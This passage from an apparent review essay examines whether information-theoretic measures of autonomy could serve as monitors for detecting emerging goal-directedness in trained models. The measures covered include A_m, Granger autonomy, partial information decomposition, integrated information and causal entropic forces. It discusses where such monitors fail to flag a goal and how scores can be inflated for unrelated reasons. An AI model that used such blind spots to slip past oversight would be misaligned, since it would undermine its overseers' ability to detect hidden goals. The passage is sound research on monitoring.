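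The varying-goal seeker scores 2.32 bits only because its goal differs between episodes. At the start of an episode, the seeker's cell gives no information about its goal, so A_0 is also 2.32 bits. After one move, an observer who knows both cells has 1.18 bits of uncertainty left, and none once the seeker reaches its goal. So A_m is highest before the goal has affected anything. If the random walker held in memory a random number from 1 to 5, redrawn each episode and never used, it would score 2.32 bits on both measures at every step.

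Bertschinger and colleagues also define a "causal" version of their measure for when the investigator knows how the system and environment interact. If an experimenter sets the script player's clock at random, the script player scores 2 bits in every cell. The thermometer scores 0, because changing its reading has no effect on the next one. Intervening shows whether the system or the environment is responsible for a correlation, but the fixed-goal seeker still scores 0.

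### What a long history leaves over

Albantakis objects that if the history length m is large enough, A_m may capture only random noise inside the system. If an agent has no internal randomness and always starts in the same state, its full sensory history determines its current state, so A_m is 0 when m covers that whole history. In small networks that Albantakis evolved to follow paths, A_m was about 1 bit when the task required memory, but the agent had probably learned this bit from its surroundings, and a longer history might have reduced A_m to 0. Albantakis argues against discounting memory altogether, because memory frees a system from reacting only to the present.

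In a language model agent, the noise comes from the random sampling of words. The agent's internal activity at each step is a fixed function of the text it has read and written so far, so for someone who knows everything it has read, the only uncertainty is in the sampling. If a user assigned the agent a goal in a message, the goal would contribute to A_m only if the history did not extend back to that message. A goal built into the weights by training would be the same in every run, so it would contribute to neither A_m nor A*.

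Bertschinger and colleagues also have reservations about the measure, which they tested on simple automata, an agent moving through space, gliders (patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life) and a model of a self-producing cell. They concede that even the causal version cannot handle joint effects like the lamp's, where it makes no sense to attribute the outcome to one side alone. They found that the division between system and environment, which they had taken for granted, was more problematic than it seemed.

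### Granger autonomy

Estimating A_m from records means counting how often each combination of states occurs, which soon becomes impractical. Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, adapted Granger causality instead, to measure how much the system's own past improves a prediction based on the environment's past:

G-autonomy = ln(error variance without the system's own past / error variance with it).

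If adding the system's own past halves the error variance, G-autonomy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For jointly Gaussian variables, this corresponds to half a bit of conditional mutual information, by the same argument that links Granger causality to transfer entropy. This makes G-autonomy a linear analogue of A_m, except that it uses several of the system's past values rather than only the present one.

Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, applied G-autonomy to a simulation of predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation increased it. Adaptation also makes simulated animals better at surviving, so the result cannot separate autonomy from capability. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) later suggested reformulating G-autonomy as part of a method for systems with several variables.

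The price of regression is that it finds only linear relationships. For the push-button lamp, G-autonomy is 0, although A_0 is 1 bit.

### Unique, shared and joint information

Partial information decomposition separates the information that the system and environment carry about the system's next state into four parts. A* and A_m differ in how they treat two of these parts, the information that both carry and the information that they carry only in combination.

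- Unique information of the system is available from its present state and not from the environment.
- Unique information of the environment is available from the environment and not from the system.
- Shared information is available from either one alone.
- Joint information, often called synergy, is available only to someone who knows both.

The measures then break down as follows:

A* = unique to the system + shared

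A_0 = unique to the system + joint

NTIC = shared − joint.

Of the script player's 2 bits, 0.5 are unique and 1.5 are shared. The varying-goal seeker's 2.32 bits are all unique at the start of an episode and all shared once it has reached its goal, because its walk makes information that only the memory held visible in the world. Shared information can also arise in the opposite direction, as in the thermometer, whose A* is entirely shared because the weather determines the reading.

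Unlike these examples, most systems have more than one sensible answer. Ordinary information theory supplies only three equations for the four parts, so computing them requires a further definition, and Krakauer and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that the choice of definition remains disputed. One common definition, called BROJA, considers all joint distributions that preserve the observed relationship between the system's present and next states and the observed relationship between the environment and the system's next state. The system's unique information is the smallest value of A_0 among these distributions.

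### Watching an agent learn to find food

Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, tracked all these quantities while agents learned by trial and error from rewards. They wanted to know whether autonomy rises or falls during training, so their study is the closest precedent for watching agency emerge in a trained model. They paused learning at intervals and analysed the current policy, mainly using the BROJA definition of the four parts. Another definition gave qualitatively similar results.

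In the first task, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid where food appeared in the corners. It gained 10 points for reaching the food and lost 1 for each move. Unreached food vanished with a probability of 4% per step in one version and 10% in another. The best policy is to always go after the food at 4%, but only when it is close at 10%.

The environment's state was the location of the food, if there was any. Defining the agent's state was harder, because its learning method gave it no memory. Ingel and colleagues first tried the agent's location, but the results were hard to interpret. They settled on the set of corners the agent might be heading for under its current policy, as an indication of its intention. With this choice, they could compute the probabilities exactly.

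The agent moved randomly at first, but the first four rounds of learning removed the randomness. NTIC rose during training and consisted almost entirely of shared information, meaning that the agent's destination increasingly matched the location of the food. Ingel and colleagues report in their results that A* and A_0 fell, and suggest that the best policies allow less autonomy than poor ones. In their discussion, however, they write that both measures rose for most of the training in both tasks and fell only near the end. In both accounts, the scores drop as the agent approaches the best policy.

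At the 4% setting, the agent's unique information ended at 0 because the food alone determined where the agent went. By then the agent was pursuing food as consistently as it could. A monitor that raised an alarm when unique information increased would not have detected this goal-directed behaviour as it emerged. Shared information did rise, but only because the experimenters had defined the agent's state by its destinations and the environment's state by the food, and both definitions presuppose the goal.

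Ingel and colleagues also found that drawing the initial states for the analysis at random, instead of fixing them, changed the scores considerably in the first half of training, even though the policies were the same.

### Learning a pattern by heart

The second task is closer to ordinary deep learning. The agent had to output the symbols 2, 1, 1 repeatedly, gaining 1 point for each correct symbol and losing 0.9 for each wrong one. On some passes through the pattern it could see the symbols and copy them, while on others it saw only zeros and had to remember them. Ingel and colleagues varied the probability that the symbols were hidden on a pass from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and trained 30 agents at each of the 11 settings.

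Each agent was a small neural network with a 32-unit LSTM, which carries memory from one step to the next. The experimenters sorted the memory's values into 15 bins and used the result as the agent's internal state. Every 100 training steps, they froze the network, recorded 600 time steps of behaviour and estimated the probabilities by counting. The environment's actions did not depend on the agent's, so A_0 was the recommended measure.

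In one run with 90% of passes hidden, the success rate rose from about two thirds, which an agent can achieve by always answering 1, to almost 100%, and shared information rose with it. Across all runs, shared information correlated more strongly with success the more often the pattern was hidden. An agent needs little memory when it can see the pattern, but must keep its memory synchronized with the pattern when it can't.

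On hidden passes, a successful agent in effect followed a fixed pattern, much like a clock, repeating a three-step cycle. The measures therefore did register something that emerged in training, but it was the kind of routine that a detector of goals has to distinguish from goals.

By the end of training, A_0 was a small share of the total information when at most half the passes were hidden, and most of it when more were hidden. Ingel and colleagues conclude that the agents trained with scarce observations were more autonomous. This holds only if autonomy is measured by A_0's share of the total. A_0 fell in bits as observations became scarcer, but its share rose because the total fell faster. A threshold in bits would therefore have ranked the agents in the wrong order.

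It is also unclear what the large unique share consisted of. The environment's state included the position in the pattern, so a perfect three-beat clock in the agent's memory would have counted as shared information. The memory must have held something else, perhaps how long ago the agent had last seen the pattern. Ingel and colleagues conditioned only on the environment's present state (m = 0). Conditioning on a longer history might have removed this part, as Albantakis's objection implies. Sampling error may also have contributed. Fifteen present states, fifteen next states and six environment states allow 1,350 combinations, more than twice the number of time steps recorded. Many combinations probably never occur, but a comparison with shuffled data, like Riedl's, would indicate how much sparse counts inflated the estimates.

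### Disturbing what the agent sees

Ingel and colleagues then tested whether the unique information measured in the normal task predicted how well agents would do in altered versions of it. In one version, each visible symbol had a 20% chance of being wrong. An agent that relied on memory should be able to ignore the errors. Unique information correlated with success in this version, and the correlation was stronger when the pattern was hidden more often.

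The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the errors affected only visible symbols. Only 2% of all symbols were wrong when 90% of passes were hidden, and none were wrong when every pass was hidden. The correlation was therefore strongest when errors were rarest and success in the altered task was nearly the same as ordinary success. The data also came from all stages of training, so both quantities could have risen simply because the agents were learning.

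The other version replaced the pattern with 2, 2, 2. Most agents copied the new pattern perfectly when they could see it and went back to 2, 1, 1 when they could not. The information measures had no interesting relationship with success here, and Ingel and colleagues discuss the result only briefly. But it is more informative about the agents than the correlations are, because one change to the environment showed, without any information estimates, that they read the pattern when it was available and otherwise fell back on a fixed routine.

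Ingel and colleagues leave open which quantity should count as autonomy. They lean towards unique information when the environment drives the agent and shared information when the agent drives the environment. A language model agent with tools both drives its environment and is driven by it, sometimes within one task, so a monitor would need to determine at each moment which was driving the other.

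The measure is also harder to compute for larger networks. Ingel and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there was no convenient way to estimate the four parts for continuous variables. One new method handled only one-dimensional variables, and another definition still lacked an estimator. Sorting values into bins does not scale either, since 50 internal values with only two bins each have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Seth's regression approach would handle more variables but miss joint effects. A developer would therefore have to pick a few internal variables to track, and picking the right ones requires some idea of where the model stores its goal.

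## Integrated information and the internal structure of an agent

Most of the measures so far can be estimated from the states that a system happens to pass through. Effective information requires an intervention. An investigator sets the system into each of its possible states, all with equal probability, and measures how tightly each one constrains the next:

EI = average over all states v of D[p(next state | do(v)) ‖ p(next state)].

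Here p(next state) is the average over all starting states, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much one probability distribution differs from another. EI is therefore the mutual information between a system's present and next states when every present state is equally likely. Albantakis explains that Bertschinger and colleagues' causal version of A* differs from EI only in weighting each state by how often the system occupies it.

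Effective information (EI) treats the system as a single block. The EI of two unconnected clocks is the sum of their separate values, and this total doesn't distinguish them from a single system. Integrated information, written Φ, adds a test for whether a system is one thing or several.

### The least damaging cut

A simplified version, written φ, works as follows.

1. Divide the system's units into two parts and cut every connection that runs from one part to the other, in one direction only.
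2. Feed random noise into the severed inputs.
3. Measure in bits how far the cut shifts the prediction of the next state, averaged over all present states.
4. Repeat this for every possible cut and keep the smallest loss.

If at least one cut makes no difference, φ is 0 and the system is not an integrated whole. The table gives both measures for three networks, each with two on–off units, A and B.

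| Network | EI in bits | φ in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward: A receives a coin flip from outside, B copies A | 1 | 0 |
| Recurrent: A copies B, B copies A | 2 | 1 |
| Separate: each unit flips its own value | 2 | 0 |

In the feed-forward network, the present state determines B's next value but gives no information about A's, so EI is 1 bit. No connection runs from B to A, so cutting in that direction loses no information and φ is 0. In the recurrent network, each of the four states leads to a different next state, so EI is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Cutting the connection from A to B makes B's two possible next values equally likely, which loses 1 bit. Cutting the connection from B to A also loses 1 bit, so φ is 1 bit.

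Ay and Polani showed that the recurrent and separate networks can produce identical records. EI does not distinguish the two networks either, but φ does.

The full calculation comes from integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 as a theory of consciousness. It can serve as a measure of autonomy even if the theory is wrong. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) summarises the current version, which considers what the present state implies about both the previous and next states, and allows the system to be cut into any number of parts. The calculation finds the group of units with the highest integration. Φ is the sum of the integrated information of the parts within that group and of their overlaps.

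### Two clocks with the same behaviour

In the corridor, both measures apply to the controller's memory. The script player needs a four-phase clock, which an engineer can build from two on–off units, A and B, in at least two ways. In a counter, A flips at every tick and B flips whenever A is on. In a ring, B copies A while A takes the opposite of B's value, so the pair cycles through 00, 10, 11, 01. Both clocks can drive the sequence right, right, left, left.

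| Controller | EI in bits | φ in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 0 | 0 |
| Script player with a counter | 2 | 0 |
| Script player with a ring | 2 | 1 |
| Fixed-goal seeker | 0 | 0 |
| Varying-goal seeker | 3 | 0 |

The counter scores 0 because its slower unit never affects its faster one, whereas in the ring each unit affects the other. Nobody could tell from a record of the player's moves which clock it has.

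The varying-goal seeker needs three on–off units to store one of five goals. Each unit keeps its own value, so the units do not affect one another and φ is 0. EI is 3 bits, more than the 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, because the investigator also sets the memory to three patterns that the seeker never uses. The fixed-goal seeker needs no memory, since a feed-forward rule from cell to action is enough. Using φ to detect goals would therefore give false negatives for both seekers and a false positive for one of the two clocks.

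### Ninety-seven agents that all succeeded

Albantakis compared measures of this kind on agents evolved in simulation. Each agent was a network of on–off units, with up to five sensors, four hidden units and three motor units. Mutation and selection shaped the wiring and each unit's rule for responding to its inputs. The agents had to follow a path with 45-degree turns, where symbols indicated left or right. They gained a point for each location they visited on the path and for each time step left over at the end, and lost a quarter of a point for each step off the path.

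There were three task conditions:

- The two turn symbols always had the same meanings, so agents needed no memory of them.
- The two symbols received their meanings at random in each trial, so an agent had to work out which was which and remember it.
- Four symbols were possible, again with random meanings.

Albantakis ran 50 simulations of evolution in each condition and took one agent from the last generation of each. All 50 agents in the easiest condition completed every path, as did 31 of the 50 with two random symbols and 16 of the 50 with four. These 97 agents also completed two new paths, but their networks were quite different. In every condition, some networks had loops between hidden units, while others had no loops except single units that fed back into themselves.

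The comparison covered four families of measures. Structural measures describe the wiring, such as the size of the largest group of units that can all influence one another. Informational measures, such as A*, A_m and NTIC, use recorded activity. Causal measures, such as EI and Φ, use interventions. Dynamical measures describe how varied the network's activity is and how long it takes to settle under constant inputs.

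Observed A_m fell from about 1 bit to almost 0 when the task required no memory, and it hardly varied among agents in the same condition. The causal version of A_m was also higher when the task required memory, but it varied considerably among agents in the same condition. The two versions had a correlation of 0.70. One dynamical measure, the compressibility of the network's activity, ranked the conditions in opposite orders depending on whether Albantakis used recorded activity or activity after a perturbation.

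Φ was 0 for every agent without a loop between hidden units, however well it followed the path. Among the agents with such loops, Φ was highest in the condition with two random symbols.

Another causal measure traces each motor state back to the sensor and hidden states that caused it, and calculates the hidden units' share of the causal strength. This share varied widely within every condition and correlated with none of the other measures of autonomy. One agent from the easiest condition had a high share but a Φ of 0 and a low self-determination score. This can happen when hidden units cause the actions but mostly pass on what the sensors have just received.

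Observed A_m, a behavioural measure, therefore shows roughly how much an agent has to remember to do its task, and any successful agent will score about the same. Φ and the hidden units' share are structural measures, which show how a particular network does the task. Albantakis concludes that two systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in autonomy. The experiment is less clear evidence for this than the two clocks, because the agents used different strategies and some of the variation in their causal scores may reflect differences in behaviour. Evolution had also selected all 97 agents for following paths, so the comparison could not show whether any measure separates systems with a goal from systems without one.

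### A program and the computer that runs it

Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe two systems that behave identically. One is a network of four units that form a single integrated whole. The other is a simple computer of 117 units that simulates the network, taking eight updates to compute each of its steps. The computer as a whole has an integrated information (Φ) of 0, and it breaks up into 24 small groups, each with a low Φ.

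The researchers replaced the four-unit network with one that followed different rules and had a very different causal structure. The computer simulated the new network just as faithfully, but the computer's own causal structure stayed simple and much the same. The researchers add that enlarging the computer to run more sophisticated programs would not change this.

A structural measure is attractive for detection because two trained models might differ only in their internals, behaving alike in every test while pursuing different goals. But if the measure describes the hardware, its value will barely change when a program that pursues a goal replaces one that does not. An investigator would have to apply the measure to the network that the software implements, which integrated information theory does not count as the physical system.

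### Obstacles in a trained network

If an investigator treats the artificial neurons as the units, Φ is 0 for most language models. Most are Transformers, in which each layer passes its results only to later layers within a single pass. No connections run from later layers to earlier ones, so a cut in that direction loses nothing. Φ is therefore 0 by construction, whatever the model learns in training.

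A recurrent network avoids that problem, but the size of the search is still a problem. A network of n units has 2ⁿ − 2 one-way cuts into two parts, which is 2 for two units, 14 for four and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. The calculation also requires knowing what follows each of the network's states, which are about as numerous as the cuts. The full theory requires further searches over groups of units and over coarser and finer descriptions of them. Marshall and colleagues propose testing only the most promising cuts and estimating the error by sampling, but so far this is a research plan.

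Activations are also continuous, and no probability distribution makes all values of an unbounded variable equally likely. An investigator must therefore sort the values into bins, and the number of bins affects the score. A unit that keeps its value has an EI of 1 bit with two bins and 3.32 bits with ten, and its EI grows without limit as the bins get narrower. Barrett and colleagues note that it is uncertain whether Φ itself stays bounded as the description becomes finer.

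They also point out that the formulas have no unique answer for systems whose next state depends on earlier states as well as the present one. This matters for large models because an investigator has to reduce thousands of activations to a few variables, and those variables rarely capture everything that determines their next values.

Researchers often compute simpler quantities instead. Barrett and colleagues insist on calling these substitutes proxies because the original quantity is undefined, so nobody can say how far they are from it. In simple simulated systems, different proxies often moved in opposite directions when the same parameter changed.

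### Whether reading its own output makes a model recurrent

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next pass. Φ has to be 0 unless this feedback counts as recurrence.

One answer is that it does, because what late layers compute in one pass determines the token, and the token affects early layers in the next pass. *PENCIL* (2025) uses this loop to build a token-by-token generator that simulates any Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, at one token per step. Written reasoning can also hold intermediate results that a single pass could not compute.

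*Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) gives the opposite answer, arguing that each pass is purely feed-forward and that successive passes can exchange extremely little information. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) similarly contrasts a recurrent network, which updates a hidden state at each step, with a Transformer, which builds its summary anew from the whole preceding text.

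The disagreement is largely about what counts as the system and what counts as one step. There is no loop within a single pass. If a step is one token and the written text belongs to the system, there is a loop, and replacing the returning token with a random one would usually change what the model writes next. Information can get from late layers back to early ones only through that token, which carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The simplified φ therefore cannot exceed 16.6 bits per step, even for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

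The dispute matters less for detection than it might seem, because every language model that generates text has this loop, including one that recites a poem. Finding the loop therefore doesn't show whether a model has goals.

### Integration in very large systems

In *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018) calculated φ for a system of infinite size. They used an Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, in which each unit points up or down and tends to follow the average of all the others, with a strength set by a single number J. Because every unit has the same connections, the least damaging cut always isolates a single unit, so they did not need to search for it.

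They considered only effects on the future, and allowed the effects of the cut to build up over many steps. In the long run, φ measures how much the whole system would respond to a slight weakening of its connections. Just above J = 1 it is approximately

φ = ½ · √3 (3 − 2J) / (2√(J³(J − 1))).

This gives 4.2 at J = 1.01 and 43 at J = 1.0001, and it grows without limit as J approaches 1. These values are distances between distributions, not bits. J = 1 is the critical point, where the units change from pointing in random directions to mostly agreeing. Aguilera and Di Paolo suggest that living systems may have to stay near such points to remain integrated as they grow. They also say that in large systems, how φ grows with size and time can be more informative than its value.

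They also compared the integration of a region alone with that of the region and its surroundings together. In simple cases where the region could adjust how strongly it was coupled to its surroundings, this comparison identified the region as an agent. The comparison is useful for finding boundaries, but the underlying score measures sensitivity, which a magnet at its critical temperature also has. The shortcut also depends on uniform connections, which training does not produce.

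### Φ computed on language models

Two recent studies computed Φ from language models after reducing their activations to a handful of on–off variables. Li (2025), in *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, gave four open models people's written answers to theory-of-mind tests, which ask what somebody else believes or intends. Li reduced the activations for each token to four numbers and recorded only whether each was above or below its average. This leaves 16 possible states, few enough to calculate Φ. Li then checked whether better answers had higher values and found no statistically significant indicators of the kind the theory predicts. The models only read the answers, so the result has little bearing on how they act.

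In *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026) used a similar reduction to reward a model during training. Rewarding Φ itself worked less well than rewarding a simpler quantity, which is high when each state reliably leads to one particular next state and follows from one particular previous state. With careful tuning, rewarding this quantity shortened the model's answers by up to 31% on unfamiliar tasks while keeping accuracy close to the original model's.

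Both studies treated the order in which states occurred in a text as if it showed causation, and neither set the model's internal state from outside. Akbari and colleagues' result also suggests that a model can raise such a score by writing more tersely, so it could easily cross a threshold for reasons unrelated to agency.

### Joint information between attention heads

Integrated information decomposition is a different method despite its name. It extends partial information decomposition to two variables that change over time. Because it is calculated from recorded activity, its scores can be positive in a feed-forward network. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) applied it to models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

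The models wrote 100-token answers to prompts ranging from grammar correction to imagining underwater humans. At each token, the researchers recorded the strength of each attention head's output as a single number. (For the DeepSeek model, they used its experts, subnetworks that process different tokens, instead of heads.) For every pair of heads, they split the information that the pair's current values carry about its next values into 16 parts. They kept two of these parts, the joint information that remained joint at the next token and the shared information that remained shared. They then ranked the heads by each quantity and subtracted one rank from the other.

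Heads in the middle layers had mostly joint information, while those in early and late layers had mostly shared information. In the small model Pythia-1B, whose developers saved copies throughout training, this pattern was absent at the start and formed gradually. This is one of the few times researchers have watched an information-theoretic structure emerge in a language model.

The structure matters for ability. Switching off heads in rank order, starting with those that had the most joint information, changed the models' output more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the highest-ranked quarter of heads lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to random heads or to those with mostly shared information. The researchers also trained one model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, updating only half of its heads at a time. Updating the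 half with the most joint information gave the best results, about 1.4 standard deviations better than updating a random half, though with only five runs per method. Supervised training on worked solutions showed no such difference.

All this evidence concerns competence. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the pattern may be a marker of "learned competence or intelligence". They did not vary a model's goal or compare models with different goals. Joint information would be expected to rise during training in any model that was getting better at mathematics.

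The published score would also be hard to use as a detector. It is the difference between two rankings of the same heads, so its average across heads is 0 in every network, including an untrained one. It shows where joint information is concentrated in a model, but not how much there is. Reducing each head's output to its strength also discards the content, so an equally strong output about a different goal would produce the same record.

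Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, defend the general approach but describe its limits. The full decomposition becomes intractable at six or more variables, so results like these describe pairs of heads and could miss information that only larger groups carry. The theory also does not specify which parts, target or timescale to use. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues counted each generated token as one time step, and acknowledge that Transformers allow other choices.

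Riedl and Rosas also conjecture that when a model reasons in writing, it combines some information in the text instead of in its internal activity. They predict that reasoning models will have less joint information within each pass than ordinary ones. If they are right, this score could fall as a model gets better at carrying out long plans.

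## Causal entropic forces and the tendency to keep options open

Causal path entropy depends on how many different futures are open to a system from its present state. Unlike integrated information, it does not depend on how the system works inside. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) proposes that a system pushed towards states with more varied futures will start to behave intelligently. According to Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, the two researchers suggest that intelligence stems from an impulse to control future events. This reverses the order in science fiction, where machines become intelligent first and then seek control.

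### The force

Physicists already knew of entropic forces. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its molecules have more possible arrangements when it is slack. Wissner-Gross and Freer count whole paths through time instead of arrangements at one moment. The causal path entropy of a present state X is

S(X, τ) = −k Σ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X),

where the sum (an integral in continuous space) runs over all paths of duration τ that start in X, and Boltzmann's constant k only sets the units. The causal entropic force is

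F(X, τ) = T ∇S(X, τ).

The gradient ∇S points in the direction that increases path entropy fastest. The "causal path temperature" T sets how strongly the force pushes the system that way, and τ sets how far into the future the paths extend. Wissner-Gross and Freer show that the force is also an average of the random pushes the surroundings might give next, with each push weighted by the diversity of the long-term paths it makes reachable. This diversity includes the movements of every object in the system, even if the force acts on only one of them.

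Unlike empowerment, path entropy also counts futures that the system does not control. A leaf in a gusty wind has many possible paths and therefore a high path entropy, but its empowerment is 0. (The "causal entropy" that Brian Ziebart defined in 2010 is a different quantity, which concerns the randomness of an agent's actions given what it has observed so far.)

### Four simulations and what they had built in

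Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the force to four simulated mechanical systems.

- A particle in a box moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls.
- A cart with a hanging pole swung the pole up and balanced it, although the force acted only on the cart. From the upright position, the cart can easily swing the pole to any other angle.
- In a tool-use puzzle, a large disc stood for an animal, a small disc for a tool, and another small disc for an object stuck in a tube too narrow for the animal. The large disc knocked the tool into the tube, which freed the object.
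- In a cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments each had a handle on the same string. They lined up, pushed down on both handles together and so pulled an object within reach.

The puzzles resemble tests that biologists give to chimpanzees, crows and elephants. The formula contains no preference for the object, although an observer would naturally say that the large disc wanted it. A free object can move in more ways than a stuck one, and these movements count towards the path entropy.

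The researchers nevertheless made many choices that shaped the results. They enclosed each system, because the force vanishes where the dynamics are the same everywhere. The force also vanishes if nothing is random, so they added noise to the parts it acted on. In the cooperation puzzle, they chose masses and drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone. They also made the task harder by setting the starting positions so that the two discs had to coordinate their timing. Interesting behaviour appeared only when the force could overpower the system's own dynamics and the horizon was long enough, which for the pole meant longer than it takes to swing through half a circle.

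The largest addition was the force itself. Ball (2013) observes that nothing in physics makes the particles obey it and that the researchers imposed it. The researchers suggest that natural selection might favour organisms that behave as if such a force acted on them. Later work such as *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) likewise uses path entropy to steer simulated agents, not to detect agency in systems built by others.

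### A second reason to walk to cell 3

If we treat all distinct two-step sequences of cells in the corridor as equally likely, the path entropy is the logarithm of their number.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct two-step paths | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Path entropy in bits | 2.32 | 3.00 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 2.32 |

Path entropy rises by 0.68 bits from cell 1 to cell 2 and by 0.17 bits from cell 2 to cell 3. The force therefore pushes an agent towards the middle cell and weakens as the agent gets closer. The agent walks to cell 3 and stays there, as the fixed-goal seeker does. Even an experimenter who moves both agents to random cells will see no difference in their behaviour.

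Lengthening the corridor can distinguish the two explanations. If the experimenter adds cells 6 and 7 at the right-hand end, cells 3, 4 and 5 all have nine two-step paths. Starting from cell 7, the agent that follows the force stops in cell 5, where the gradient disappears, while the fixed-goal seeker continues to cell 3. But the experimenter must already have both explanations in mind to design this test.

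As with classical empowerment, the scores in the table are the same for all four controllers. When the measure uses each controller's actual policy instead, the random walker scores 3.17 bits from cell 3 and the varying-goal seeker scores 2.32 bits at the start of an episode. The script player and the fixed-goal seeker score 0, so the measure ranks the random walker above both goal seekers. The same problem would arise with a language model agent, since making its choice of words more random would be enough to raise its path entropy.

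*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (Mann and Garnett, 2014) treats the equal weighting of paths as a statement of the observer's ignorance rather than as a force. In its simplest example, eight agents choose between two doors, one leading to four further options and the other to one, but nobody knows which is which. If every final option is equally likely for each agent, all eight choose the same door 17% of the time, compared with 0.8% if each tosses a coin. The agents appear to follow one another, although the model specifies no communication and they are not trying to maximise entropy.

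### Two objections from physicists

Kappen (2018) argues in *Comment* that the force should be zero in these simulations. If time advances in steps and the next state depends only on the present one, path entropy is the sum of the average entropies of the individual steps. In simulations of this kind, each step adds Gaussian noise, so the next state has a Gaussian distribution, whose entropy depends on its variance, ν, but not on its mean. Gravity and the pole's angle change the mean but not ν. If ν is the same in every state, path entropy is too, so its gradient, and therefore the force, is zero.

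Making the steps infinitely short does not fix the formula, because path entropy then diverges. Path entropy can be defined relative to a reference process, but Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify one. Walls that absorbed particles could create a force, but Kappen notes that the simulated walls are elastic. A path that bounces off an elastic wall is the mirror image of the path that would have continued without the wall, so the wall does not reduce the variety of paths. Kappen allows that the argument may fail when some variables are hidden, which might explain the results for the two puzzles but not for the particle or the pole.

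The force in the corridor comes entirely from the walls. In an endless corridor, every cell has nine two-step paths, so there is no force. Even with walls, the force depends on how we describe a path. If we record pushing against the wall and staying put as different events, every cell again has nine paths, or 3.17 bits, and the pull towards the middle disappears.

Wissner-Gross and Freer do not seem to have published a reply to Kappen. The pole did swing up in their simulation, but if Kappen is right, the published formula does not explain why.

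Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, claims priority by comparing Wissner-Gross and Freer's main equations with similar ones that Canessa published in 2004. Both sets define a force as temperature multiplied by the gradient of an entropy, but this is the general form of an entropic force. The equations also differ in that Canessa's probabilities describe the states a system may be in, while Wissner-Gross and Freer's describe paths through time.

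### Looking for food without wanting it

The maximum occupancy principle is a later proposal that avoids Kappen's objection, because the number of available actions can differ between states. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state s as

V(s) = average of Σ γᵗ [α H(action | state) + β H(next state | state, action)],

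where the sum runs over all future time steps t. The agent chooses the policy that makes this value as high as possible. The weight α rewards varied actions, β rewards unpredictable results, and γ, which is less than 1, discounts the future. In most of the experiments β is 0, so the agent values only variety in its own actions.

One experiment placed such an agent in four connected rooms with food in a corner of each. Every step used one unit of energy, and an agent that ran out was dead and could only do nothing from then on. With plenty of energy, the agent wandered through all four rooms. When its energy ran low, it headed for the food with little or no variation. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this "a distinct mark of goal-directedness", although the agent received no reward for eating.

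In another experiment, a simulated mouse lured a cat around an obstacle and then reached the unguarded food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A second mouse, which earned a point for each step it stayed alive, went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits, even though the experimenters had added enough random actions to match the two mice's lifespans. Both mice sought food and avoided the cat, so the variety in their routes distinguished the two objectives better than the outcome did.

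In the experiment most relevant to detection, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared two ways of making an agent eat more. They gave one agent a reward for food and varied how much that reward counted relative to action entropy. They gave the other no reward and varied how much energy it could store. The first agent ate more often when the reward counted for more, and the second ate more often when its energy store was smaller. The two curves look very similar, so an observer who saw only the eating rate could mistake an agent with a small energy store for one that strongly values food. Enlarging the store would reveal the mistake, because the unrewarded agent would then largely ignore the food.

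An agent that acts "without reward" still maximises a quantity that its designers chose, and Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that they also built in a survival instinct. Physically, death breaks down the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, which raises entropy, so death should attract an agent that seeks entropy. The simulated agents avoid death only because the model defines it as a state with a single action. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), which extends the principle to worlds with hidden states, also assigns dead agents a value of zero.

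Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' supplementary tests show that the agent's behaviour depends heavily on the list of available actions. When they measured action entropy relative to the number of actions available, staying alive gave the agent no advantage over dying, and it moved at random and soon died. Behaviour in the corridor is just as sensitive to the list. If moves into a wall are unavailable, as in their experiments, a very far-sighted occupancy maximiser spends a third of its time in cell 3 and a twelfth in each end cell. If it can push against the wall, it has three actions in every cell and behaves exactly like the random walker.

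A positive β makes the agent value noise as well. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) considers a choice between two actions, READ, whose result is certain, and NOISE, whose result is a coin flip. When α and β are both 1, the optimal policy chooses NOISE two-thirds of the time.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

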